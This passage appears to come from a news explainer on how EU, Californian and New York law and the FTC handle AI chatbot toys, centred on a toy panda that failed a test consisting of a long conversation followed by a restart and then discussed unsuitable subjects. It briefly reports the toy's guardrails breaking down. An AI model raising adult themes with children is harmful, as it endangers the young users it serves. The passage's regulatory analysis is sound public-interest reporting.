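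The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a child's age to distort the child's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. That ban might cover a toy that urged a child to jump off a roof, but probably not a toy bear that began discussing an unsuitable subject.

California and New York will remove the panda from sale. New York's attorney general can pursue its maker or any shop that stocks it, while in California a family would have to sue. Elsewhere in the United States, the FTC can act against false advertising, such as a company's promise that its toy never discusses adult themes when it does. A company that says less about safety may be harder to pursue. FoloToy, for example, did not promise robust guardrails.

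None of these laws requires the test that the panda failed, a long conversation followed by a restart. SB 1119's audits could include such a test for chatbots outside the toy ban. Parents who already own the panda would have to run the test themselves.
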